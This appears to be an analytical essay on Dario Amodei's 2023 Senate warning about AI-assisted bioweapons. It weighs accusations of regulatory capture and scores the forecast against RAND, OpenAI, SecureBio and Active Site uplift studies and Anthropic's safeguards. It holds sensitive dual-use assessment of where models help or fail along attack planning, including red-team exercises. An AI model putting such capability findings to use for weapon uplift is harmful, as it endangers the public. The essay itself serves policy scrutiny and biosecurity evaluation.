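Hawley came to the hearing suspicious of the industry's money. In his opening statement he described a nightmare in which AI belonged to "one or two or three corporations that are basically governments unto themselves". He then asked Amodei how much of Anthropic Google owned. Amodei didn't remember the exact figure but guessed "low double digits". When Hawley cited press reports of a $300 million investment for at least 10% of the company, Amodei said that sounded broadly correct. He added that Google controlled no board seats and that the relationship was mainly about hardware, since the investment came with a commitment to spend money on cloud computing.

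Hawley worried that Google might build Claude into its search engine to hold people's attention and sell them things. He never suggested that the biological warning served either company. But when Amodei said Anthropic tried to make its models ethical, Hawley answered that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology. A company that helps define which models are dangerous has a similar power.

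According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal said that agencies often "become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate", and proposed letting private citizens sue as a check. He saw witnesses nodding. A company that wanted a compliant regulator would not normally welcome lawsuits from the public, but nodding did not commit the witnesses to supporting the proposal.

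Amodei's remarks on open-weight models fit the critics' charge best. He granted that the models released so far posed limited risks. But he thought "open source" was a misleading name for the large ones because it suggested small developers improving their work quickly. These models came from much larger entities that spent tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars on training. He wanted to treat those entities' obligations as a separate category and to challenge advocates of open release to find guardrails that were harder to get around.

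Blumenthal had just cited Meta, the obvious example of such an entity. He and Hawley had written to the company about its LLaMA models. A strict rule would therefore have hurt a company far richer than Anthropic, which doesn't match the usual picture of a large company crushing start-ups. But it would also have hurt start-ups that built their products on Meta's free models, and some of them might have become Anthropic's customers.

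Bengio went further than Amodei, although he had no model to sell. He said he had been a staunch advocate of open source throughout his scientific career, but that governments could act immediately to stop the release of more large pretrained models. He also argued for keeping for-profit companies out of research on defences against rogue AI, because the objective of that research should be "single minded". His reasoning applies equally well to a company that tests its own product for biological dangers and then reports the results to Congress.

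### The critics and their own interests

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the charge against Amodei by name. In a 2023 post that Futurism quotes, he accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of "massive corporate lobbying" and of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". In an interview that October, he blamed a "superiority complex" among leading companies that thought only they could develop AI safely, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. The second accusation is slightly different, because a company that sincerely believed only it could be trusted might ask for the same rules as a cynical one.

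LeCun also thought people overstated the biological risk of open models. When SecureBio's experiment with an open-weight model came out, The Decoder reported his view that the real danger was regulation that left AI in the hands of a few corporations. Meta, his employer, had an obvious interest in this argument because its AI strategy relied on releasing LLaMA openly. LeCun disclosed his post at Meta, along with his professorship at New York University, when he addressed the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023 (LeCun, 2023, *Testimony of Yann LeCun*).

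Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told an Australian newspaper in 2023 that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were creating fear of human extinction for that reason. Business Insider (2023) described this as an apparent attack on Altman and Hassabis. Ng's comments to the newspaper were about extinction rather than biological weapons, but he discussed both in December at the Senate forum that Casagrande addressed.

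Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, granted that some people who spread fears about AI were sincere, then listed what others stood to gain. Large companies could use licences and reporting rules to "pull up the ladder" behind them, nonprofits could raise money to fight "phantoms", and individuals could collect speaking fees. Ng's own firm, AI Fund, which published the statement, builds AI start-ups, and these benefit from free models and light regulation.

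Ng compared a chatbot's advice on biological weapons to its tips for winning an Olympic medal, which may be sensible but leave the medal as hard to win as before. As evidence, he said he had spoken to biologists, most of whom seemed to think that making such a weapon was hard even with AI. He didn't name them or say how many he had asked. In the same statement he complained about people "simply appealing to authority", but he was making the same kind of appeal as Amodei, based on less work.

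The best-known version of the charge came two years later. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

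Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a rebuttal, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks was a venture capitalist, so he made his money from start-ups, and he spoke for an administration that was in open dispute with Anthropic over regulation. His post did not identify any false statement by Anthropic, about biology or anything else.

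All three critics therefore had a stake in lighter rules, so a senator who ignored everyone with a stake in the outcome would have had to ignore them as well as Amodei.

### What the consultants sold

The biosecurity experts at Gryphon had no language model to sell, but their firm also stood to gain from the warning. Anthropic had hired it, and its business grew with concern about the problem. Casagrande told the forum that Gryphon's work for developers included red teaming, controlled experiments, biosecurity policies and evaluations for continual testing. By then it was building evaluations for several companies, and a law requiring the testing Amodei wanted would have created a much larger market for them. Casagrande also admitted that there had been no large comparison with other sources of information, which a client could pay his firm to carry out.

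Having several clients made Gryphon less dependent on Anthropic, but not independent of AI developers as a group. Casagrande wrote that he was glad the leading companies had "engaged us". Neither he nor Anthropic published the fee.

A reader who knows only that Anthropic paid Gryphon can't tell whether to adjust the findings up or down. The drug companies in Goldman's example wanted good news about their products, but Gryphon gave Anthropic bad news. Bad news would have disappointed an ordinary client, but the critics argue that Anthropic could use it.

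Casagrande's candour counts in his favour. He volunteered RAND's mixed early results and the limits of the red teaming, which someone who only wanted to sell evaluations would have had good reason to keep quiet about.

Deloitte bought the assets of Gryphon, then a small independent firm, nine months after the hearing, and Gryphon's specialists moved to Deloitte. Deloitte advertised their AI safety work but also planned to develop AI applications in health with them. Washington Technology's *Deloitte acquires public health research firm* (2024) presented the deal mainly as a way to help government agencies detect and respond to disease, and reported that the parties did not disclose the terms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the work on language models added to the price. Gryphon's long record with federal agencies may have been worth more.

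The relationship with Anthropic continued after the sale. Anthropic used Deloitte's private questions to test Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and that October Deloitte said it would make Claude available to about 470,000 of its staff, which made it one of Anthropic's largest customers. This deal matters to anyone who treats Deloitte's tests of Claude as independent, though it can't have influenced a study from 2023.

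### The offer to slow down

The best evidence for Amodei's sincerity is in his written statement, where he accepted that strict testing might substantially slow AI development and that this "may be a necessary outcome". Anthropic depends on new models for its income, so a slowdown would presumably cost it money. People rightly give more credit to a statement that goes against the speaker's interests.

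But the offer carried little risk in July 2023, when Congress was not close to passing such a law. A slowdown that binds every company also hurts a company much less than slowing down alone, and it can protect whichever company is already ahead. In his next sentence, Amodei said he hoped the standards would instead make companies "race to become the first company technologically capable of safely deploying" future systems. Anthropic, which specialised in safety research, could expect to do well in that race.

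The details of Amodei's requests are also mixed evidence for the objection. The cybersecurity standards would have applied to Anthropic itself. Money for NIST would have favoured no particular company, and Ng, who thought the fears overblown, asked for it as well. Amodei also wrote that third parties and government should lead red teaming on national security, which would have reduced Anthropic's control. But a critic could fairly object that he suggested mandating the tests "for all models", with no exemption for small developers, although he told the senators that nobody thought smaller models were seriously dangerous.

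Bengio and Russell, who did not run AI companies, wanted rules at least as strong as Amodei's proposals. Both supported licences and a national agency, while Amodei was open to either a new agency or wider powers for existing ones. Russell pointed out that the recalls he wanted could put a company out of business. He also answered no when Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself.

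Their support shows that someone could favour strict regulation without having a financial stake in Anthropic. Ng might reply that professors also benefit from alarm, and Bengio did ask for very large investments in safety research. Still, two academics with no product to protect are more persuasive on this point than Amodei. Their support is much weaker evidence for the biological claim, because neither had tested a model to check it.

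### What Anthropic did afterwards

Anthropic's response to real legislation is more informative than an offer in testimony. The first big test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Lansing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company publicly opposed the bill, but that account is incomplete. In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators that it could not support the bill without amendments. It didn't want the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, and preferred to hold companies liable if a catastrophe showed that their own safety plans were inadequate. The legislature made many of the changes Anthropic wanted. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

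This episode is awkward for both the company's critics and its defenders. If Anthropic had been using fear to impose costs on its rivals, it should have favored the strict version of the bill, but it asked for a milder one. Yet at the 2023 hearing Amodei had described the best case as "basically prior restraint", in which tests stop a dangerous model before anyone can use it. A year later, when a bill had a chance of passing, his company argued against much of the enforcement that would take place before any harm occurred.

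In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which Lansing calls far weaker. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and most of its heavier duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million a year. These limits address much of Sacks's complaint about start-ups, at least for this law. But the law falls far short of the tests Amodei had asked Congress to require, and it required little change from Anthropic, which already published a framework.

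In a 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. They probably annoy customers as well, since one Anthropic model that SecureBio monitored left most harmless biology prompts unanswered until early November 2026. Anthropic may earn some of this money back from corporate buyers who value its reputation for caution. But if the company thought its biological warning was merely useful publicity, it could have run a much cheaper filter and said the same things in public.

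The warnings have also caused Anthropic political trouble. In its IPO filing, the company told investors that its positions on AI safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists several disputes with Washington that the company disclosed, including a court case over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. Companies have legal reasons to disclose every possible risk in such a filing, and not all of these disputes came from safety warnings. Even so, if Anthropic hoped that raising alarm would win the government's favor, the strategy had gone badly by 2026.

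The Google stake that Hawley asked about implies that Anthropic was worth at most about $3 billion at the time. On 19 November 2026, its first day as a public company, it closed at about $1.76 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. That is nearly 600 times as much. Most of the increase surely came from products that people wanted to buy. But Anthropic also used its concern about safety to present itself to investors. Its prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and its president, Daniela Amodei, told the audience at the Nasdaq that its safety-first culture set it apart from other technology companies.

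By then, people who took the dangers of AI seriously were also accusing Anthropic of self-interest. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before the listing, accuses the company of using "safety branding" to court investors and employees while it weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Its signatories include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company built around open models, and Nate Soares, who runs a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction. The Center for AI Safety, which hosts the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Amodei signed, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

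Anthropic answered that it wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and to make companies compete on safety. Amodei had told the senators much the same in 2023. This position is coherent, but it means the company has always expected safety to be good for business, so its sincerity and its commercial interest are hard to separate. Its continued launches of more capable models don't settle whether it was sincere. They would look hypocritical if Amodei had warned that nobody should build such systems, but his written forecast was about what would happen without adequate safeguards.

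### A motive does not make the claim false

Anthropic clearly had a motive for giving the warning. The case is strongest for publicity and reputation, and weaker for wanting to burden small rivals with regulation, given how the company responded to the two California bills. A motive doesn't show that Amodei was wrong about biology, and people who distrust Anthropic disagree about the risk. Soares and Adler distrust it because they think advanced AI is dangerous, while Sacks distrusts it because he thinks the fear is manufactured.

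What a motive does affect is how much a listener should learn from the company's word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a senator starts with a 30% belief that models will soon give serious help to attackers, and that a company would warn the Senate 80% of the time if this were true. The value of its warning depends on how often it would say the same thing if it were false:

| Chance of a warning if the danger is not real | The senator's belief after hearing the warning |
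|---|---|
| 10% (little to gain) | 77% |
| 50% (a good deal to gain) | 41% |
| 80% (would warn either way) | 30% |

In the worst case, the senator learns nothing from the warning and stays at 30%. The company's motive is no reason to go lower, so a critic is mistaken to conclude "there is no danger" from "they would say that anyway." The senator would need to look for better evidence.

A company's motive matters less when others can check its evidence. If it publishes its questions, the model's scores and the scores of human experts, a rival can repeat the test, and the result won't depend on who first ran it. A motive can still influence what the company tests and publishes. It might release one alarming result and withhold three reassuring ones, so readers also need to know what other tests it ran. Amodei's testimony gave the public neither scores nor a list of tests, so the senators had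 good reason to give it less weight in 2023. Casagrande's account deserves more weight than Amodei's because he volunteered the study's weaknesses.

The same applies to the critics. Meta's strategy is no reason to think LeCun was wrong about open models, and experiments with and without such a model can test his claim. Ng expected AI to let drug companies produce many cures quickly and cheaply before it let a poorly funded group make dangerous organisms. People could check this prediction without access to any company's secrets.

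## Whether the two-to-three-year forecast came true

Amodei's forecast of two to three years pointed to a date between July 2025 and July 2026. By the end of that period, language models could answer hard practical questions about virology better than most specialists, and beginners did much better on written biology problems when they used the models. The one large trial in a real laboratory found no clear advantage for beginners, but it used models from the start of the period. The leading companies had added safeguards by then, so nobody could observe how many more people could have carried out attacks using models without them.

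### Claims that can be scored

The forecast combined several claims, and some of them did better than others:

| Claim | What would confirm it by July 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Models can supply the missing knowledge | An unguarded model gives expert-level help along the whole path to a weapon | Largely true, but not for "all" the pieces |
| Beginners gain real ability | Beginners with a model outperform beginners with only the internet | True for written work, unproven in a laboratory |
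| Many more people could carry out a large attack | A large rise in the number of people able to do it | Unproven |
| This happens if safeguards are absent | The same rise, with no adequate safeguards in use | Impossible to score while companies guard their best models |

Amodei's advice to target 2025 and 2026 matches his two-to-three-year forecast, though he also saw "some chance of 2024", which would be earlier.

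Amodei's written testimony gave only a vague probability, a "substantial risk", which makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. If a reader takes "substantial" to mean 25%, and a sceptic would have said 2%, the danger arriving on time would favour Amodei by 12.5 to one. If it didn't arrive, the result would favour the sceptic by only 1.3 to one (98% against 75%). But Amodei also told the senators that the risks were "likely" to come in two to three years. If "likely" means 70%, a miss would favour the sceptic by more than three to one, so it would count more heavily against his spoken answer than against his prepared text.

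### The experiments of 2023 and early 2024

The RAND experiment that Gryphon helped with was the first serious attempt to measure how much language models help people plan an attack. In its main comparison, 12 teams of three wrote plans over several weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models. Specialists then graded how workable the plans were. RAND's report, published in January 2024, found no statistically significant difference between the plans from teams with a model and those from teams without one, and the graders did not think any plan would work.

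This seems to differ from the preliminary results that Casagrande had given the Senate forum a month earlier, in which a model significantly improved the operational side of the plans but not the scientific side. Both accounts could be true, because RAND's main finding was about whether a plan would work as a whole, and better logistics would not make a plan with bad science work. Casagrande may also have been using "significantly" in its everyday sense, or describing scores that changed as more grades came in. With only four teams in the control group, one unusually good or bad plan could change the average a lot.

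The published result deserves more weight than the preliminary one. But an experiment this small could have detected only a very large effect, so it is weak evidence that the models gave no help.

OpenAI published a larger trial the same month. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. All the participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and experts marked the answers out of ten. GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

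The biologists may have gained more because they were better able to recognise a right answer from an unreliable model, although the difference could also be due to chance. The beginners gained a quarter of a point out of ten, far from what Amodei feared. What he gave "some chance of 2024" did not happen, at least with the models in these two experiments.

RAND's researchers did not expect their result to last. Anthropic later quoted their advice that it was "prudent to monitor future developments in LLM technology".

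### What the models know

In spring 2025 SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the practical knowledge that virologists usually pick up at the bench. Its questions are about experiments that have gone wrong, and many include images. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes how SecureBio's tests compare models with people. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every true one. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and their colleagues. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities.

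The average expert scored only about 22%. Claude Mythos 5 scored about 56%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026. (Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for the public.) The gap between the model and the experts is real, but smaller than the raw scores make it look, because an answer counts as correct only if all five statements are judged correctly. If the judgements are independent, a score of 22% corresponds to judging about 74% of the statements correctly, and a score of 56% to judging about 89% correctly.

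A test like this also gives the model a list of possible answers, so Anthropic added two longer tasks in which the model has to design a whole process for obtaining a dangerous agent. Anthropic considered any score above 0.80 notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one task and 0.91 on the other. Anthropic attributed the lower score to shorter answers that skipped small steps, rather than to a drop in capability.

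Specialists from Deloitte, which had taken over Gryphon's staff, were still testing Claude three years after the hearing. They found Mythos 5 more capable and realistic than its predecessor, and better at criticising its own work. Other reviewers thought it could provide design help that few people could give on demand.

The reviewers also found that the model proposed complicated designs when simpler ones were more likely to work, and that it invented citations and data. Its first plans were too optimistic, and its instructions stayed superficial until an expert improved them. In a separate exercise, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic attack on paper, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

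An earlier trial gives a rough idea of how many gaps remained in the spring. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, people using that model wrote virology protocols with an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the older Claude Opus 4.6. This is fast progress, but a single critical failure is enough to stop the work, and nobody produced a complete protocol with either model.

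Amodei was therefore mostly right about knowledge, though o3's result came slightly before the two-to-three-year period he forecast. He judged the pace better than most of the specialists the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed. But he told the senators that models might fill in "all" the missing pieces. A month or two before the period ended, the best model Anthropic had tested still could not produce a plan without serious gaps.

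### Beginners with a computer

Anthropic ran an experiment like RAND's with newer models. It gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and Anthropic reported in September 2025 that participants with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

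RAND had found no significant difference with a similar design less than two years earlier. Better models most likely explain the change, though the two studies differed in other ways and Anthropic was testing its own product.

Zhang and colleagues ran a broader comparison, using eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity and models from several companies. They gave beginners far longer than most tests allow, up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks. Beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But they still got most answers wrong, with accuracy of just over 17%, compared with about 5% for the internet-only group.

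On three of the four tests with expert scores, beginners with language models beat the experts. But the experts had much less time per question and no language models, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Comparing the two groups of beginners is fairer.

The study was also small, despite its many thousands of words of notes and answers. Ten people without a scientific background did the multiple-choice and written problems, taking turns to work with and without the models. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did the longer computing tasks. Participants inevitably knew whether they had a language model, so some may have tried harder when they did.

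The models often did better alone than with a beginner's help. Zhang and colleagues think this is because people had not learned to use the models well. If so, uplift could grow as beginners get more practice, even if the models don't improve.

The claim that beginners would gain ability had therefore come true for written work by about the middle of 2025, when Amodei's two-to-three-year period began. But language models are best at the written part, and an attacker would also have to make the weapon.

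### Beginners in a laboratory

In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory experiment with eight participants and fairly basic tasks, and found no sign that Claude helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet, and Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think. The experiment was too small and its tasks too easy to be strong evidence of this, and a much larger trial soon suggested the opposite.

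*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes Active Site's trial in full. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more dangerous work. Nobody taught the participants how to do them, and they had to work out which materials to ask for. The researchers turned off the models' safety classifiers, so the result reflects what the models could do without that protection.

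Four of the 77 participants with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of those rates is 0.79, which, taken at face value, means the models made beginners about a fifth less likely to succeed.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial's results are roughly compatible with any true ratio in that range. If 6.6% of beginners can finish with only the internet, the true rate with a model could be as low as 1.6% or as high as 17%. At the low end, models would be seriously hindering beginners, perhaps by giving them confident but wrong advice, while at the high end they would be more than doubling the number who succeed.

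The interval is so wide because only nine people finished. One more success among those with a model would have made the groups almost equal, and four more would have raised the ratio to about 1.6. The trial could not establish whether the models helped, so "no significant difference" is not proof that they were useless.

Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. On one basic task, 69% of participants with a model succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and the model group finished about six days sooner. That group also got at least slightly further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main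 result.

Participants with a model asked for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models often got the details wrong. Over the eight weeks, this group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without a model became more convinced that one would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

Righetti proposed that uplift in trials like this one would be worrying if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus in a laboratory. From a baseline of 6.6%, that would be a success rate of 16.6%, which is just inside the interval. The best laboratory trial so far therefore cannot quite rule out the level of uplift he considered dangerous, although Active Site's volunteers and tasks do not exactly match those in his threshold.

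Another problem is the age of the models. The trial ran from June to August 2025, at the beginning of Amodei's period, and the models of July 2026 were considerably better. Higher test scores alone are not a good reason to expect better laboratory results, however, because mid-2025 models already scored higher than specialists on written tests while giving beginners little or no measurable help at the bench.

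### Why the companies added safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, including classifiers that block a narrow range of answers about weapons. In June OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach the level it calls "High" in biology. At that level, a model could meaningfully help beginners with some relevant training create a biological threat.

With these decisions, two competing companies began to treat the danger as real almost exactly two years after the hearing. That timing seems to fit, but neither company said that a model had reached the point the forecast described. Anthropic called its decision precautionary because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it didn't think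 it acceptable to wait for a biological threat to occur before deciding which safeguards were sufficient. It admitted that its assessments relied on assumptions that are hard to test, and it placed o3, which had outperformed most of the virologists, below the High level.

In July, ChatGPT agent became the first model OpenAI treated as High capability, though the company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe biological harm.

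Precaution was reasonable because a company that waits for proof may get it from an attack, which would do much more harm than an unnecessary filter. But being unable to rule out the risk does not show that Amodei's forecast came true.

The companies' language became stronger over the next year. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping beginners cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with its stronger protections "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities". In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) stated that Fable 5 could give a malicious person "significant uplift", which it explained as capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. Amodei had told the senators something very similar about knowledge that couldn't be found on Google or in textbooks.

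Anthropic was more cautious in the detailed assessment behind that post. One of its thresholds, nearly the same as Amodei's forecast, is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as past the threshold and protected it accordingly, but wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes. It would have put the model in this category unless there were compelling evidence against doing so. About six weeks before the forecast's deadline, Amodei's company was not certain that the forecast had come true.

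Anthropic's assessments of its smaller models varied. On 30 June, it judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons, but said it was uncertain about this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out on 24 July, one day before the three years were up. Anthropic treated Opus 5, like Mythos 5, as able to help people with basic technical training, but not to replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon.

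### Tests of the newest models

By 2026 Anthropic was mostly testing whether its models could help trained scientists do something new. Its strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in language models. Each pair had 16 hours to use Mythos 5 to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three pairs with a general microbiologist beat all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

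Anthropic thought this suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. It may have, but there were only six teams. If all six had been equally good, the general pairs would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team also had the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

Each team that planned a catastrophic attack had a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. They said Mythos 5 helped most with the operational side and least with obtaining and producing the material. Casagrande had described a similar pattern in RAND's preliminary results. If the pattern holds, models are weakest at the part of the task that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has always considered the hardest.

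Anthropic's next upgrades did not change this assessment much. In September, MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 and agreed that the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. It criticised the judgement for relying heavily on a few people, since some exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. It also thought Anthropic should have let outsiders check the conclusion before release.

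Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, four months after the forecast's deadline. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, quoted the model's system card on another set of research exercises. In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made "subtle yet pervasive" errors of judgement, such as exaggerating how original an idea was. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. He complained that Anthropic did not say what score would have crossed it, and doubted that these methods would give advance warning if somebody found a way around the models' weaknesses.

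This evidence shows little about beginners. Anthropic already assumes that its best models can help people with basic training, so it has less reason to find out whether they can. That assumption is sensible for choosing a model's safeguards, but it leaves Amodei's main claim without a laboratory test on the models that existed when his forecast period ended.

### What safeguards hide

The last claim, that many more people would be able to attack, depends on how many people are in each group and how much AI helps them. Righetti used a simple model to estimate this for lone attackers and very small groups. He estimated that about 89,000 people could already engineer a dangerous virus without being stopped. If AI passed his laboratory threshold and could also coach people in planning an attack, the number would rise to about 981,000, assuming no new precautions. The yearly chance of an epidemic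 from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1%.

That would certainly be "many more actors". But the figures are estimates of what would happen if AI crossed the threshold, and no trial has shown that it has. They also depend heavily on judgement, and Righetti's range for the higher number runs from about 206,000 to nearly five million.

Nobody had carried out such an attack when Transformer looked into the subject in early 2026, but this is almost no evidence either way because large biological attacks are so rare. Righetti estimates that the chance of a year without a lone-attacker epidemic is 99.85% without AI's help and about 99% with it. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that the risks are harder to assess in bioscience than in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026). One good reason, given by Batalis, is that cybersecurity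 researchers can study a huge number of successful and failed attacks.

*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the chats. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that state-backed research groups were among those involved. That headline goes further than the evidence, because research that could support a weapon may have an innocent purpose. The users were also trained scientists, whereas Amodei had warned about beginners.

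Safeguards make it even harder to tell whether the forecast came true. If few beginners misuse Claude, that may be because the model can't help them enough, because the filters stop them or because very few people want to try. The filters on the best models have been strict. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August it cut these diversions by about 85%, mostly to help people with everyday questions about health and education, but still kept the model from being used for professional virology. Restrictions continued in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a public model with strong biology safeguards and a less restricted version that vetted organisations can apply to use.

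Safeguards were much weaker at the start of the period. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used models from the first half of 2025, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with both good and harmful uses. Guardrails existed, but they were not very good for part of the period, so it is unclear whether the condition in Amodei's written forecast was met.

Companies can check what information a model can provide by testing a version without safeguards, and Anthropic and OpenAI both do. They can't use these tests to find out what the public would have done with such a model. Open-weight models come closest to a natural test because users can remove their safeguards, but it is hard to know what people do with a model on their own computers.

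A new laboratory trial could still answer much of the question. Active Site showed that beginners can safely work on harmless tasks with the models' classifiers turned off, and researchers could repeat its trial with a model from July 2026. If 6.6% of beginners succeed with only the internet, the new trial would need about 640 participants, roughly four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting that a model doubles that rate.

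## What the warning changed in Washington

Three months after the hearing, President Biden signed an executive order on AI with several provisions about biological weapons, one of which covered nearly the same danger Amodei had described. But Biden had promised an order before Amodei testified, and White House officials had already heard about the danger directly from Casagrande. President Trump revoked the order before anyone could begin to check Amodei's forecast.

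### How senators and reporters heard the warning

Blumenthal clearly believed the witnesses. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he called their views "objective, fact-based" and said their warning had "really graphic content" and ought to spur Congress to create an oversight body. It is less clear that he understood Amodei's part of the warning. Amodei had described people using AI to get knowledge they lacked. When Blumenthal returned to biology in his second round of questions, he talked about "superhuman AI" that might develop a pandemic virus "on its own", or decide by itself to contaminate Washington's water supply. Amodei had placed such dangers from autonomous machines further off and thought them hard to legislate for.

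*Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, a summary from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, made the same change. It covered elections, rogue AI, China, incident reporting and open models, but left out the biosecurity study. The only pandemic virus it mentioned was one that a superhuman AI might make. Asked about that possibility, Amodei had named two dangers (biological risks in two to three years, and autonomous models perhaps not long afterwards), but the summary included only the second.

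The forecast also became an argument for American chip factories. When Hawley asked about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, Amodei said he expected "some of these very scary applications" in two to three years, while moving chip production might take five to seven. Hawley agreed that securing the supply chain was "absolutely critical". But new factories would do very little to stop a beginner from misusing an existing model.

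The evidence that senators of both parties were alarmed about biology in particular is weak. Reuters reported bipartisan alarm focused on a biological attack, but neither senator it quoted was talking about biology. Blumenthal spoke of human extinction, and Hawley spoke of making sure that AI would be good for the American people. Only Blumenthal took up biology in the hearing.

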